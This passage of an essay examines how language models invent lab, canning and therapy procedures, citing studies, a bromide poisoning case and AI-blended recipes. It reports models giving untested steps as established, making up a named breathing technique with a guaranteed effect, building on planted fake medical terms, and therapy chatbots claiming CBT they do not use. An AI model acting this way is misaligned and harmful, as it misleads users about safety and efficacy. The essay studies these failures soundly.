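The failures are harder to interpret. Suppose a student follows a model's instructions for the banana-scented liquid and gets nothing. The student might have forgotten the strong acid, or the bottle of alcohol might contain something else. To rule out these causes, a chemist could run a trusted procedure and repeat the model's, using the same bottles and equipment for both. If the trusted procedure works and the model's fails again, the instructions are at fault. The chemist would still have to change one step at a time to find the bad one, and then search the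 literature to see whether the model had garbled a real instruction or made one up.

No large study of laboratory procedures appears to have measured what share of failures comes from invention. The corrupted procedures in the QFANG study come closest, since a senseless reagent resembles an invented step. But the researchers inserted those errors themselves, so the results show how a judge responds to such errors, not how often models make them. Sun and colleagues list "hallucinated actions", unordered steps and redundant steps among the problems with models' biology procedures. Their score combines the number, order and content of the steps, so a low score could come from any of these.

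### New methods that worked

Two projects by OpenAI show that models can sometimes improve on published methods, so novelty alone does not explain why invented procedures fail.

In the first, GPT-5 worked on a standard method for molecular cloning, in which scientists put a piece of DNA into cells that then copy it. OpenAI ran the project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes how the model suggested changes, scientists carried them out and reported the results, and the model used those results to suggest further changes. The final version was 79 times as efficient as the original, according to OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025).

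When GPT-5 first suggested these changes, no experiment supported them. They weren't invented procedures, however, because everyone involved treated them as proposals to test.

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a second project, in which GPT-5.4 worked with an automated laboratory run by the company Molecule.one. The system generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Chemists reviewed the highest-ranked ones and chose four to test.

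One proposal was to add a mild oxidant, such as TEMPO, to a reaction that joins carbon and nitrogen atoms in drug-like molecules. The chemists found the idea surprising. The laboratory ran 10,080 small reactions. The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated some of the reactions by hand on a larger scale, and the yield improved for 11 of 14 pairs of starting materials.

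Even with the improvement, most of the reactions yielded 30% or less, and three of the 14 pairs tested by hand didn't benefit. An unqualified instruction to add TEMPO would overstate how reliably it helps.

People also wrote the prompts, corrected some of the experimental plans and ruled out one solvent because it might react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. A chemist who copies a procedure from a chatbot may have none of these checks. Developers can warn users about this. *Fine-tuning large language models to generate single-atom catalyst synthesis procedures* describes a model trained on 2,964 publications about catalysts and presents its output as an aid to planning and "not as authoritative procedures". But a warning in a journal article won't help someone who sees only the model's steps.

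The laboratory tested three other proposals, and experiments supported two and disproved one. Chemists had picked these four from the best of thousands, so the success rate of three in four doesn't apply to the model's ideas in general. The proposal that failed had passed the same ranking and expert review as the ones that worked.

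## Food: recipes whose danger cannot be seen or tasted

Home cooks judge food by how it looks, smells and tastes, without the instruments a chemist has. Weisskirch (2026) warns in *Botulism Is Rare Because We Do It Right* that food containing the toxin that causes botulism, a paralysing illness, may look, smell and taste normal. A cook could therefore follow a recipe that produced such food and think it had worked.

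The toxin comes from *Clostridium botulinum*, a bacterium that lives in soil and water. Its spores, dormant forms that survive harsh conditions, do no harm until they reach somewhere moist and warm enough, with little oxygen or acid. A sealed jar of vegetables can provide these conditions, allowing the spores to germinate and the bacteria to produce the toxin. Symptoms usually begin 12 to 36 hours after the meal, by which time other people may have eaten from the same jar.

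Botulism from food is rare. Laboratories in the United States confirmed a median of 19 cases a year between 2001 and 2017, and 17 patients died over the whole period. Weisskirch says it is rare because most people preserve food by methods that work.

### What makes a canning recipe a tested recipe

Home canning means sealing food in jars and heating them so that the food keeps at room temperature. A tested recipe is one that experts have checked for safety using laboratory measurements. According to Mississippi State University Extension, a public education service, such a recipe sets the ingredient amounts, jar size, processing time and temperature, pressure, and acidity of the food.

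Acidity determines how the cook has to heat the jars. Spores can't germinate in food that is acidic enough, such as most fruit, so boiling water is sufficient. Meat and most vegetables contain too little acid, so the cook has to destroy the spores. In boiling water this would take 7 to 11 hours, according to figures Weisskirch cites. A pressure canner shortens the time by making the water boil at a higher temperature.

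The heat also has to reach the centre of the jar and stay there long enough. A large jar takes longer to heat than a small one, so each size needs its own processing time. The National Center for Home Food Preservation warns that packing too many tomatoes into a jar stops heat from getting through properly and may leave harmful bacteria alive. Leaving out the liquid has a similar effect, because heat moves more slowly through a dry jar.

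Water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitudes, about 95 °C at 1,500 metres, so a boiling time that is long enough on the coast can be too short in the mountains.

A cook can't tell whether any of these settings is right by reading the recipe, because 40 minutes and 90 minutes both look like reasonable processing times. University of Illinois Extension's *Credible Food Preservation Resources* recommends following tested recipes without changes or substitutions. It also advises against recipes published before 1994, because most processing times in older books are inadequate.

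### Half the acid in the same jar

Suppose a tested recipe for pickled peppers uses 500 grams of sliced peppers and 500 millilitres of vinegar at 5% acidity, which means 5 grams of acetic acid in every 100 millilitres. A model writes a version with 250 millilitres of vinegar and 250 millilitres of water. The jar looks just as full, but the liquid now contains 12.5 grams of acid instead of 25:

> 5% × 250 ml ÷ (250 ml + 250 ml) = 2.5%

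The peppers are mostly water, so they dilute the acid further as it soaks in. Once the acid has spread evenly through a litre of peppers and liquid, its concentration is about 1.25%, compared with 2.5% in the tested recipe.

A cook wouldn't learn much by testing the liquid before it goes into the jar. *Clostridium botulinum* can't grow below a pH of about 4.6 (a lower pH means more acidic). Vinegar at 5% has a pH of about 2.4, and diluting it to 2.5% raises this only to about 2.6. But peppers neutralise some of the acid, and the middle of each piece has to end up below 4.6 too. Whether the smaller amount of acid is enough depends on the vegetable, the size of the pieces and how tightly the cook packs them.

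Some tested recipes also add water to vinegar, so a cook can't reject the altered pepper recipe just because it contains water. The difference is that somebody has measured the result in the tested recipes. Even a small reduction in acid can matter. In Ohio State University's *Safe at home*, a food safety specialist warns against canning with vinegar at 4% acidity, which contains a fifth less acid than the 5% kind, while the altered recipe removes half the acid.

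The altered recipe reads as well as the original, and the peppers would taste milder, which some people would prefer. If the model was reproducing a tested recipe and got the vinegar wrong, this is a slip, but if it put the recipe together itself and wrote that the jars would keep for a year in a cupboard, the procedure is invented. The cook can't tell which happened, but can look up a tested recipe instead.

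Eating the peppers without falling ill is weak evidence that the recipe is safe. Weisskirch reports that people often defend unsafe methods with remarks such as "My grandmother did it this way for fifty years and nobody died". Suppose an unsafe method let toxin form in one jar in 1,000, and a family ate 20 jars a year for 50 years. The chance that none of those 1,000 jars contained toxin would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With one bad jar in 10,000, it would be about 90%. Many families could therefore use a dangerous method for a lifetime without anyone falling ill from it.

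### What evaluators have tested

No published study appears to have checked chatbots' canning instructions against tested recipes. Oklahoma State University Extension (2026) warns that AI-generated recipes look tempting and tells people to use research-based sources, but it gives no error rate. The nearest evidence comes from the food industry, where companies must document how they keep food safe. Food Safety Magazine reports that people there use ChatGPT and similar tools to draft hazard plans and operating procedures.

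The University of Idaho has published two tests of ChatGPT on such documents. In *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?* (October 2024), Verburg-Hamlett asked it for a hazard analysis of raw milk, a good manufacturing practice policy and a procedure for cleaning a commercial mixer. Some results were promising, but others fell well short.

The second test appeared in February 2026 but used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. In *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, Verburg-Hamlett scored each section of three new documents from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (correct). The supplier questionnaire scored 82.1%, the pest control programme 86.1% and the internal audit policy 97.7%.

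Most of the faults were omissions. The questionnaire covered whether a supplier had allergen controls, for example, but not which allergens its products contained or whether those products shared equipment with other foods.

ChatGPT's pest control programme had a more serious fault. It put bait stations along the interior walls as well as the exterior ones, and monitoring blocks inside production areas. Verburg-Hamlett calls this a critical inaccuracy, because both belong only outdoors and a food factory should use only live traps inside. Bait stations usually contain poison, so a factory that followed the programme could put rodent poison close to food.

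This mistake had little effect on the score. The section containing it had other faults too but still received half a mark out of one, so together they lowered the programme's total by half a mark out of nine. ChatGPT also wrote that the programme complied with a named federal regulation on keeping pests out. Verburg-Hamlett gave that section full marks because it cited suitable rules, but a manager who relied on it would have less reason to question the bait stations.

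One specialist scored one answer to each request, so these percentages could differ with another answer or another scorer. Newer models may also avoid the error.

Proulx, a food scientist at Niagara College in Canada, asked several chatbots how to test apple juice that keeps at room temperature. Only one recommended testing for patulin, a toxin that mould produces on apples, so a producer who relied on any of the others could miss it. The chatbots also suggested tests for bacteria, such as *Listeria*, that have little relevance to pasteurised juice.

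*Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, a review article, describes a study in which nutrition experts compared ChatGPT's diet plans with clinical guidelines. Agreement ranged from 55.5% for sarcopenia (muscle loss) to 73.3% for a form of liver disease. Diet plans differ from recipes, however, and these figures don't show whether a cook could safely prepare the meals.

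People have cooked recipes created with AI, mainly to find out whether they taste good. Şener had 118 untrained tasters rate three products. The lowest average score was 6.58, and 6 counted as acceptable. Tasting can identify an unpleasant dish, but it can't detect botulinum toxin, which has no taste.

### Whether models do worse than cookbooks

A fair comparison has to include recipes written by people, and cookbooks set a low standard for safety. According to Quality Assurance Magazine, Katrina Levine, Ben Chapman and colleagues at North Carolina State University examined 1,497 recipes involving raw meat, poultry, seafood or eggs from 29 bestselling cookbooks. They checked whether each recipe gave an internal temperature to cook the food to, and whether that temperature was safe.

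Only 123 recipes, or 8%, gave a temperature, and 34 of these gave unsafe information. That left 89 recipes, about 6% of the total, with reliable guidance. Nearly every recipe gave some other sign that the food was ready, such as colour or texture, but none of these signs was reliable. The most common was cooking time, in 44% of recipes. A fixed time can undercook a chicken straight from the fridge, which needs longer than one that has been standing in the kitchen.

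If a model imitated these books perfectly, about 94% of its recipes for such dishes would lack a safe temperature. The model would be copying this omission from its sources, not inventing it. Later training might make the omission less common, since people who grade answers may prefer recipes that mention a safe temperature.

Nobody appears to have counted temperatures in chatbots' recipes in the same way, so we don't know whether models do better or worse than cookbooks. Researchers could easily find out by asking a model for the same 1,497 dishes and applying the same three checks. The food procedures in How2Bench can't answer the question. A missing temperature can count as a critical failure there, but a model's recipe can pass without one if the web version gives none either.

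Sources on canning are more mixed. Tested recipes are freely available online, but Weisskirch describes an internet "overflowing with posts championing unsafe practices", and a model may also have learned from books published before 1994. If it repeats a processing time from one of those books, its advice is outdated rather than invented, but no safer.

A model can also do worse than its sources by combining them badly. In *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, Kvapil and Fajčík (2025) tried to trace 20 recipes by the open model Mixtral back to material on the web. They collected 18 online recipes for each dish, and seven people spent 148 hours comparing them with Mixtral's versions.

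The annotators found all but eight of the 247 ingredients in those pages under the same name. The researchers then searched for each missing ingredient together with the name of the dish, and each time found a recipe that used it. Of the actions, 29 (8.1%) never appeared in quite the same form. Twelve of these came from one pasta dish, for which Mixtral explained how to make fresh pasta while all the web recipes used ready-made pasta.

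Kvapil and Fajčík infer that Mixtral uses only ingredients that appeared in its training data. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't have the training data and a page they found online may not have been in it. The results are still consistent with the idea that models build procedures from familiar parts.

But the annotators compared only ingredients, tools and actions, not amounts, times or temperatures. The diluted pickles would pass this comparison, because vinegar, water and peppers all appear in real recipes. The researchers also generated five versions of each recipe and kept the best, so the study doesn't show how often Mixtral writes bad ones.

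### Recipes blended from several authors

In November 2025, food writers complained that Google's AI summaries were mixing their recipes with other people's. The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* gives the example of a Christmas cake by Eb Gargano, who runs the website Easy Peasy Foodie. An AI version of the recipe gave a baking time of three to four hours at 160 °C for a 6-inch cake. Gizmodo reports that Gargano's own page gives an hour and a half at the same temperature.

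Some larger fruit cakes need three or four hours, so the time may have come from a recipe for one of them. Each number could be right in its original recipe, even though the combination is wrong. Neither article describes anyone baking the cake, but a cook who did would probably smell the problem well before the time was up. The cook wouldn't notice the mistake if a model combined the processing time for a small jar of beans with a large jar.

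In February 2026, two other food writers, Adam and Joanne Gallagher of the website Inspired Taste, cooked one of these blends, according to PPC Land. They made their own key lime pie alongside a version that Google's AI Mode had presented under their brand name. The AI version used two cans of condensed milk instead of one, reduced the lime juice, and left out the cream, lime zest and sugar.

The Gallaghers preferred their own pie. Their many searches had returned a different recipe nearly every time, and they picked one that would be edible. They also lose visitors when Google displays a full recipe, so they aren't neutral judges. But anyone can compare the two ingredient lists and see that the AI version isn't theirs.

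Google has since made the original recipes easier to reach by adding links to recipe sites in March 2026, although Search Engine Roundtable (2026) doubted that this would stop the blending. By July, AI Mode was showing recipe links at the top of its answers, according to Android Authority's *Google tweaks AI Mode to highlight recipe creators* (2026). The links only help cooks who open the original recipe instead of following the summary underneath.

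None of this shows how often blending produces a bad recipe. Futurism's *Slippery Slop* notes that Bloomberg spoke to 22 independent food creators for its investigation. They naturally described the mistakes they had noticed. Measuring the rate would require someone to check or cook every recipe in a random sample of AI recipes.

### Bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented case of poisoning. A 60-year-old man had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He found plenty of advice on cutting down on sodium but none on chloride, so he decided to experiment on himself by eating less chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

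He then went to an emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that weren't there, and after he tried to escape, doctors held him on a psychiatric ward. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after leaving.

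He would have had little warning from the taste of his food. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, describes the taste as very like common salt and suggests that patients with epilepsy take it on bread, butter or eggs. The hospital's first blood tests were also misleading, because a large amount of bromide makes the usual test for chloride read too high. He appeared to have too much chloride after avoiding it for three months.

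Bromide can replace chloride in some settings. Sodium bromide is an ingredient in some swimming pool disinfectants, and the man's doctors thought the answer he read was probably about a use such as cleaning. Bromide can also replace chloride inside the body, where it is harmful. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* explains that bromide has a similar size and the same charge as chloride, so it can pass through the same channels in nerve cells and disrupt the brain's activity.

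The instruction "use bromide instead of chloride" reads the same for a pool and for dinner because it leaves out the circumstances and the goal, which differ. Someone who applies the pool instruction to food makes a new claim, that a person can eat bromide every day without harm, and nothing supports it.

The 1871 note doesn't support it either. It recommends bromide as a drug, at about 4 grams a day, and someone who replaced all their salt gram for gram would probably take more than that. The man had also cut out salt while taking bromide, which may have made matters worse. *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy* (1902) reports that doctors could halve a patient's dose of bromide if the patient also ate less salt.

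It isn't clear how much of this procedure came from ChatGPT. The doctors never saw his conversation and write that they will never know exactly what he read. Live Science states that the chatbot suggested the swap, but the doctors couldn't establish that. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

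If the man received a similar answer, ChatGPT gave him a fact without saying when it applies, and he turned it into a procedure. If ChatGPT recommended bromide for his diet, it invented the procedure itself. He would have been poisoned either way, but a checker looking only for false statements might have passed the answer in the first case.

One case shows that this kind of harm can happen, but not how often. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many people ask chatbots for a salt substitute, how many follow the answer and how many become ill. Some cases would be hard to find. This man, for example, at first told the doctors that he took no medicines or supplements.

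Current chatbots may handle the question better. In October 2026, Illingworth asked four of them the same question, along with five common health questions, for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*. None repeated the bromide mistake, and Illingworth mainly criticized the answers for what they left out.

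## Therapy: exercises whose effect one person cannot judge

No instrument can show whether a breathing exercise helped one anxious person, because nobody can observe how that person would have felt without it. Pickling is different because a laboratory can test a single jar for toxin.

People often try an exercise when they feel at their worst, so many of them will feel better within days whatever they do. Others get worse for unrelated reasons, such as losing a job. Suppose 40% of people with poor sleep recover within a month without treatment, and an exercise raises this to 50%. Of every 100 people who do the exercise, 50 recover, but about 40 of them would have recovered anyway, and none of the 50 can tell whether they recovered because of the exercise. If the exercise did nothing, 40 of every 100 users would still recover and be satisfied with it, and some of them would recommend it to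 friends.

Researchers estimate the exercise's effect by randomly assigning people to do it or go without it, then comparing recovery between the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point difference in this example, they would need almost 400 people in each group.

Physiotherapy and fitness exercises are sometimes easier to judge. A weightlifter knows how much they can lift, and a patient can measure how far a knee bends. But a knee also heals on its own after an operation, and back pain comes and goes. Someone who tries a made-up stretch when their back pain is at its worst will probably credit the stretch when the pain eases. Pain during the exercise isn't a clear warning either, since sound exercises can hurt too.

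### Established exercises and composed ones

An established exercise is one that a treatment manual describes and that researchers have tested in trials. The manual sets out the steps, how often to repeat them and who should avoid them, in enough detail for different therapists to deliver the same treatment. Trials usually test a whole course of treatment, so an established exercise may never have been tested on its own. The evidence for it is then indirect, because it was one part of a treatment that worked.

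A model can also compose a new exercise, such as counting backwards from 30 while picturing a beach and clenching both fists on every fifth number. Each part could come from a real manual, but nobody has tested the combination. The exercise counts as an invented procedure if the model presents it as a recognised treatment for anxiety.

### Three claims in one recommendation

A model that recommends an exercise by name may be making three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

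| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The technique exists | A manual or textbook that describes it |
| It suits this problem | What the manual says about who should use it, and an assessment of this person |
| It helps | Trials that compare people who use it with people who don't |

A real exercise can be wrong for the problem it is suggested for. Slow heel drops, for example, are an established exercise for a painful Achilles tendon. If a chatbot suggests them for a sore knee, a runner can find videos of physiotherapists demonstrating them and still have the wrong exercise.

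A technique can also be real and still not help. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that models recommend, uses a fixed list of psychotherapies. The list includes a few discredited or historical practices to mark the bottom of the audit's rating scale. Two of these are conversion therapy and Emotional Freedom Techniques, in which people tap on points of the body while thinking about a problem. Both have names, practitioners and written instructions, so a search would confirm that they exist.

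When a user's question assumes that a treatment works, a model may not address whether it does. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) gives the example of chelation therapy, which removes metals such as lead from the body. When the researchers asked whether there was any evidence that it treats cancer, all four general models correctly said that no reliable data supported this. When they asked how it treats cancer, one model, Flan T5, said that doctors use it for cancer, and two others hinted that it might work before mentioning the lack of evidence. These are older models, but people who want an exercise usually ask questions like the second one, which assume that the exercise works.

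The same study found that models were more likely to repeat an unsupported medical claim when a larger share of the training documents about it agreed with it. For instance, none of the three models examined denied that magnets are effective for arthritis. A model that recommends magnets is therefore probably repeating bad advice from the web rather than inventing a treatment.

### A breathing exercise with three changes

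Suppose a treatment manual for anxiety describes a slow breathing exercise. The person breathes in for four seconds and out for six, and continues for five minutes every day. According to the manual, this may ease tension over several weeks. A user who has panic attacks asks a chatbot for help and receives this constructed answer:

> Try the Marlow Reset. Breathe in for 7 seconds, hold for 12 and breathe out for 15. Four rounds will stop a panic attack.

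The fabricated name has no effect on the user's body, but it suggests that somebody called Marlow developed and tested the method. It also makes the original harder to find, because a search for "Marlow Reset" won't lead to the manual or its warnings.

The count could matter more, although a wrong count alone would be a slip rather than an invention. Breathing out for five seconds instead of six would probably make little difference. But the manual's version has the user take six breaths a minute, and the model's has them take fewer than two, which many people couldn't keep up. Someone who is already panicking might become short of breath and take this as a sign of danger. The user would at least notice the problem and could stop.

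The promise matters most because it changes the goal from easing tension over several weeks to stopping a panic attack in about two minutes, and makes success sound almost certain. Panic attacks usually fade by themselves, so many users would believe that the breathing had ended the attack. They might then put off a treatment that works. If the user's chest pain came from a heart attack, the promise could also delay a call for an ambulance.

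Restoring the manual's name and numbers would not prevent this harm, because the user would still expect the exercise to stop an attack. Without the promise that it will, the user would have an awkward breathing exercise that they could try and give up.

### What clinicians found in chatbots' suggestions

Clinicians who have read chatbots' answers have mostly objected that the techniques didn't suit the person. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025), 17 licensed therapists and several chatbots replied to the same messages from two fictional people. One was in a family conflict over a relationship, and the other described depression and social anxiety. On average, the chatbots made suggestions 7.4 times, compared with 3.0 for the therapists, and asked for more detail 3.4 times, compared with 6.6 for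 the therapists.

The therapists then read replies from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika. They criticised the advice as generic and pointed out that the chatbots gave it without learning about the person's circumstances or checking whether the person understood it. One therapist wondered what would happen if someone did everything on the list and it didn't work.

The chatbots, which dated from May 2024, wrote more than three times as many words as the therapists, so they had more room for suggestions. The fictional people's messages were fixed in advance and never answered the therapists' questions, so the study can't show whether asking led to better suggestions. Scholich and colleagues counted suggestions without checking whether evidence supported each one.

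Newer models still give advice more often than they ask questions. *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* (Notsu, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 54 simulated messages about everyday emotional difficulties. Of the 162 replies, 137 (84.6%) suggested ways to manage feelings or thoughts, while 57 (35.2%) asked questions or invited the person to reflect. Claude asked questions or invited reflection in about two-thirds of its replies, and Gemini in fewer than one in ten.

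Notsu and colleagues warn that an answer can resemble a therapeutic technique without helping anyone. They also cite randomised trials in which chatbots built for mental health reduced symptoms of anxiety and depression. Those trials tested each chatbot as a whole, so they don't show that any particular exercise works, and the results may not apply to general chatbots.

A chatbot can also claim to use a technique and then not use it. In *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, Sobowale and Humphrey (2025) tested four popular therapy chatbots from OpenAI's GPT Store, where members of the public share customised versions of ChatGPT. Two had "CBT" in their names, short for cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The researchers saw neither chatbot use CBT techniques.

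All four chatbots scored 0 for their therapeutic approach, but in 14 of 16 conversations they earned the mark for explaining symptoms or teaching coping skills. Sobowale and Humphrey acknowledge that their framework doesn't penalise inaccurate information, so a chatbot could also earn this mark by teaching an invented coping skill. The researchers found no unsafe recommendations.

### When clinicians flag a technique

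In the largest of these evaluations, *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), 100 mental health professionals rated answers to 100 real questions from a public forum. Each question had one answer from each of three models and one that a therapist had posted on the forum. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source. They flagged any medical advice they thought only a licensed professional should give, and scored how well the answer agreed with accepted knowledge.

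| Source of the answers | Flagged for medical advice | Agreement with accepted knowledge (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 14% | 3.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.53 |
| Therapists on the forum | 17% | 2.92 |

The flagged advice included cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. Both are real and common in clinics, but the professionals objected that someone has to adapt them to the patient and supervise their use. The flags therefore show how often answers overstepped a professional boundary, which can happen even when the exercise is sound.

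The score for accepted knowledge comes closer to measuring invention, because it covers inaccurate and unsupported claims. All three models scored well on it. But each answer gets a single score, so one invented exercise in an otherwise good answer might barely lower it, and a rater might not realise that an exercise was invented if it sounded familiar.

Li and colleagues also had clinicians write questions likely to draw out particular faults. On the 20 questions meant to elicit therapy techniques, GPT-5 suggested specific techniques in 85% of its answers, Llama 3.3 in 65%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50% and GPT-4 in 20%. Any specific technique counted as a failure, so a model that recommended an established exercise would do worse than one that recommended nothing. GPT-5's high rate therefore doesn't show whether the techniques it suggested were real.

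*From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey of models in mental health, describes several tests of whether a model can correctly apply a known therapy technique, such as questioning a patient's assumptions. Each test uses a real technique chosen in advance, so a model could pass them all and still make up an exercise when a user asks for something new.

### Made-up names in medical questions

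In programming, planted-name tests showed that models often accept packages that don't exist. Researchers have also run such tests in medicine. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues gave six models 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one made-up detail. Examples in HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* include a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign".

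The models elaborated on the made-up detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce the problem lowered the average from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, it lowered the rate from 53% to 23%. However, the made-up details were tests, signs and illnesses, so the results may not apply to made-up treatments.

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models judge false treatments. The researchers took reports of real clinical trials, replaced the name of the treatment with something else, such as the made-up word "blirbex", and asked the models whether the treatment worked. With the altered reports, the models answered much as they did for the real treatment. Without any reports, they more often answered that they were uncertain.

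The models accepted a bowling ball or mustard gas as a treatment almost as readily as they accepted "blirbex". Accepting "blirbex" is reasonable if a trial report describes it, since new drugs have strange names. Telling the models to be sceptical made some difference, but even then, each model's rate of answering "uncertain" was less than 13 percentage points higher for the false treatments than for the real ones.

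Someone who asks a chatbot for an exercise usually doesn't supply trial reports, so the condition without them is closer to everyday use. The results there are only partly reassuring, because the models expressed less uncertainty when they wrote freely than when "uncertain" was one of the listed options, and some gave plausible explanations of how a toxic substance would work as a treatment.

False reports can also reach a model from sources other than the user. Researchers at Gothenburg University made up an eye disease, "bixonimania", and put fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot later described it as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). Someone could publish a fake therapy in the same way.

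*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) comes closest to measuring invented procedures in health. The researchers asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, including 45 that contained something made up. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) had at least one unsupported element, usually a citation that the researchers couldn't confirm. Only 57 (11.4%) contained what they classed as a fabricated clinical protocol. A general hallucination rate can therefore be a poor guide to how often a model invents procedures.

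All 57 were answers to questions with a planted element, but the scoring rules could only have found a fabricated protocol in such answers. Allaf and Ozcan make clear that this result doesn't show that models never invent protocols spontaneously. Their category also included answers about some made-up concepts and equations, so fewer than 57 answers may have contained false treatment steps.

### How researchers could measure invented exercises

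No published study appears to have measured how often chatbots invent therapeutic exercises, or to have tested them with the name of a nonexistent psychotherapy. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles, 12 of which mention hallucination as a risk in general discussions of harm. The reviewers conclude that nobody knows how likely hallucinations are in answers about mental health, or how they affect users. Of the 29 articles that examined the use of chatbots for support, 18 tested models on prepared cases and only two analysed conversations with patients.

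A study of invented exercises should therefore start with real requests, collected with users' consent. Researchers would give each request to several models a few times and record the name, steps, parameters and promised effect of every exercise in the answers. Two specialists would search manuals and trials for each exercise and judge the three claims separately. They would also record whether the model presented the exercise as established or as something to try.

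Researchers would also need to test the specialists, which they could do by mixing in some obscure but established exercises and some they had made up themselves, to see how often the specialists told the two apart. Human therapists could answer the same requests for comparison. If 5% of exercises were invented, a random sample of 1,000 would let researchers estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

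In a second part, half of the requests could mention a therapy that doesn't exist, and the other half, as controls, a real one that few people have heard of.

This would show how often models invent exercises, but some invented exercises might help. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to assign people at random to an invented exercise, an established one or a waiting list. They would first need to screen out unsafe exercises and tell participants that one of the exercises was untested.

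### Therapists improvise too

A therapist may shorten a breathing exercise for a restless teenager or make up a new one during a session. If that is acceptable, it may seem unfair to object when a chatbot does the same. Some evidence supports this defence of chatbots. In CounselBench, therapists' forum answers received more flags for medical advice than any model's and agreed less well with accepted knowledge, though these informal posts may not reflect how the therapists treat their own clients. Scholich and colleagues also cite earlier research in which chatbots kept more closely to cognitive behavioural therapy than human peer counsellors did.

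One difference between therapists and language models is their training. As *MyMentorLLM* (2026) describes, trainee therapists spend years studying mental illness, diagnosis and evidence-based treatments, but psychotherapy is also a practical skill. A model has probably learned from many of the same books. It usually lacks practice with clients under a supervisor who finds out what happened next. The people who grade a chatbot's answers in training can judge how an exercise reads, but they rarely learn whether it helped anyone.

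Follow-up matters for the same reason. A therapist who tries a new exercise can ask about it the following week, discover that the client has been holding their breath until they felt dizzy, and change it. Follow-up catches misunderstandings and obvious harm, but it doesn't prove that the exercise works, because one therapist with one client can't separate its effect from natural recovery any better than the client can. A chatbot could also ask how the exercise went, if the user came back.

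The therapist's exercise also comes with other help. *Waiting for a digital therapist* notes that most writers regard psychotherapy as a relationship first and a set of techniques second. So a client may benefit from a session even if the improvised exercise did nothing. Some chatbot users also feel supported, but a person who copies an exercise from a single answer gets little besides the exercise.

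Therapists are also accountable for what they recommend. A client who comes to harm can complain to the therapist's licensing body, which can demand an explanation and stop the therapist from practising. Chatbots have no such licensing body. In *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health*, Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues (2024) recommend that models take on only mental health tasks they perform well in rigorous tests, that users give informed consent, and that people oversee the models' work.

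None of these differences excuses a therapist who presents a made-up exercise as an established treatment. A chatbot could admit that an exercise is an experiment as easily as a therapist could. But a therapist would be better placed to notice if the exercise made several clients worse, and would probably drop it, whereas a chatbot could give it to thousands of people who never report back.

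## Why readers miss invented procedures

Readers have to decide whether to trust a procedure before they see what it does. Several features of procedures might make invented ones harder to notice than invented facts, but no published study appears to have compared how often people detect each. The available experiments on factual questions, medical advice and flawed directions suggest that people are bad at spotting either kind of mistake by reading, and that the main difference appears when someone tries the procedure.

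### Nothing to look up

An invented procedure can be harder to check than the date of a battle, which a reader can search for. The procedure may contain no single false statement to look up, as with the tyre instructions whose steps were in the wrong order. Even when the mistake is in one step, as in the dishwasher reset, a search may turn up nothing, and the user can't tell whether the reset is invented or just missing from the web.

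However, a false fact is easy to look up only if the reader suspects it. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in answers from a science forum and tested whether language models could find them. In 67% of cases, GPT-4o correctly judged whether an answer contained an error, compared with 50% for guessing. When the error was a single replaced term, it located the term 47% of the time.

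People also miss false facts. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, some with the help of retrieved passages or a model's explanations. Those with help were often confident when they were wrong, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they had little reason to keep checking.

### People ask because they don't know

People often ask how to do something because they don't know how, so they are poorly placed to judge the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to list possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use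 at home.

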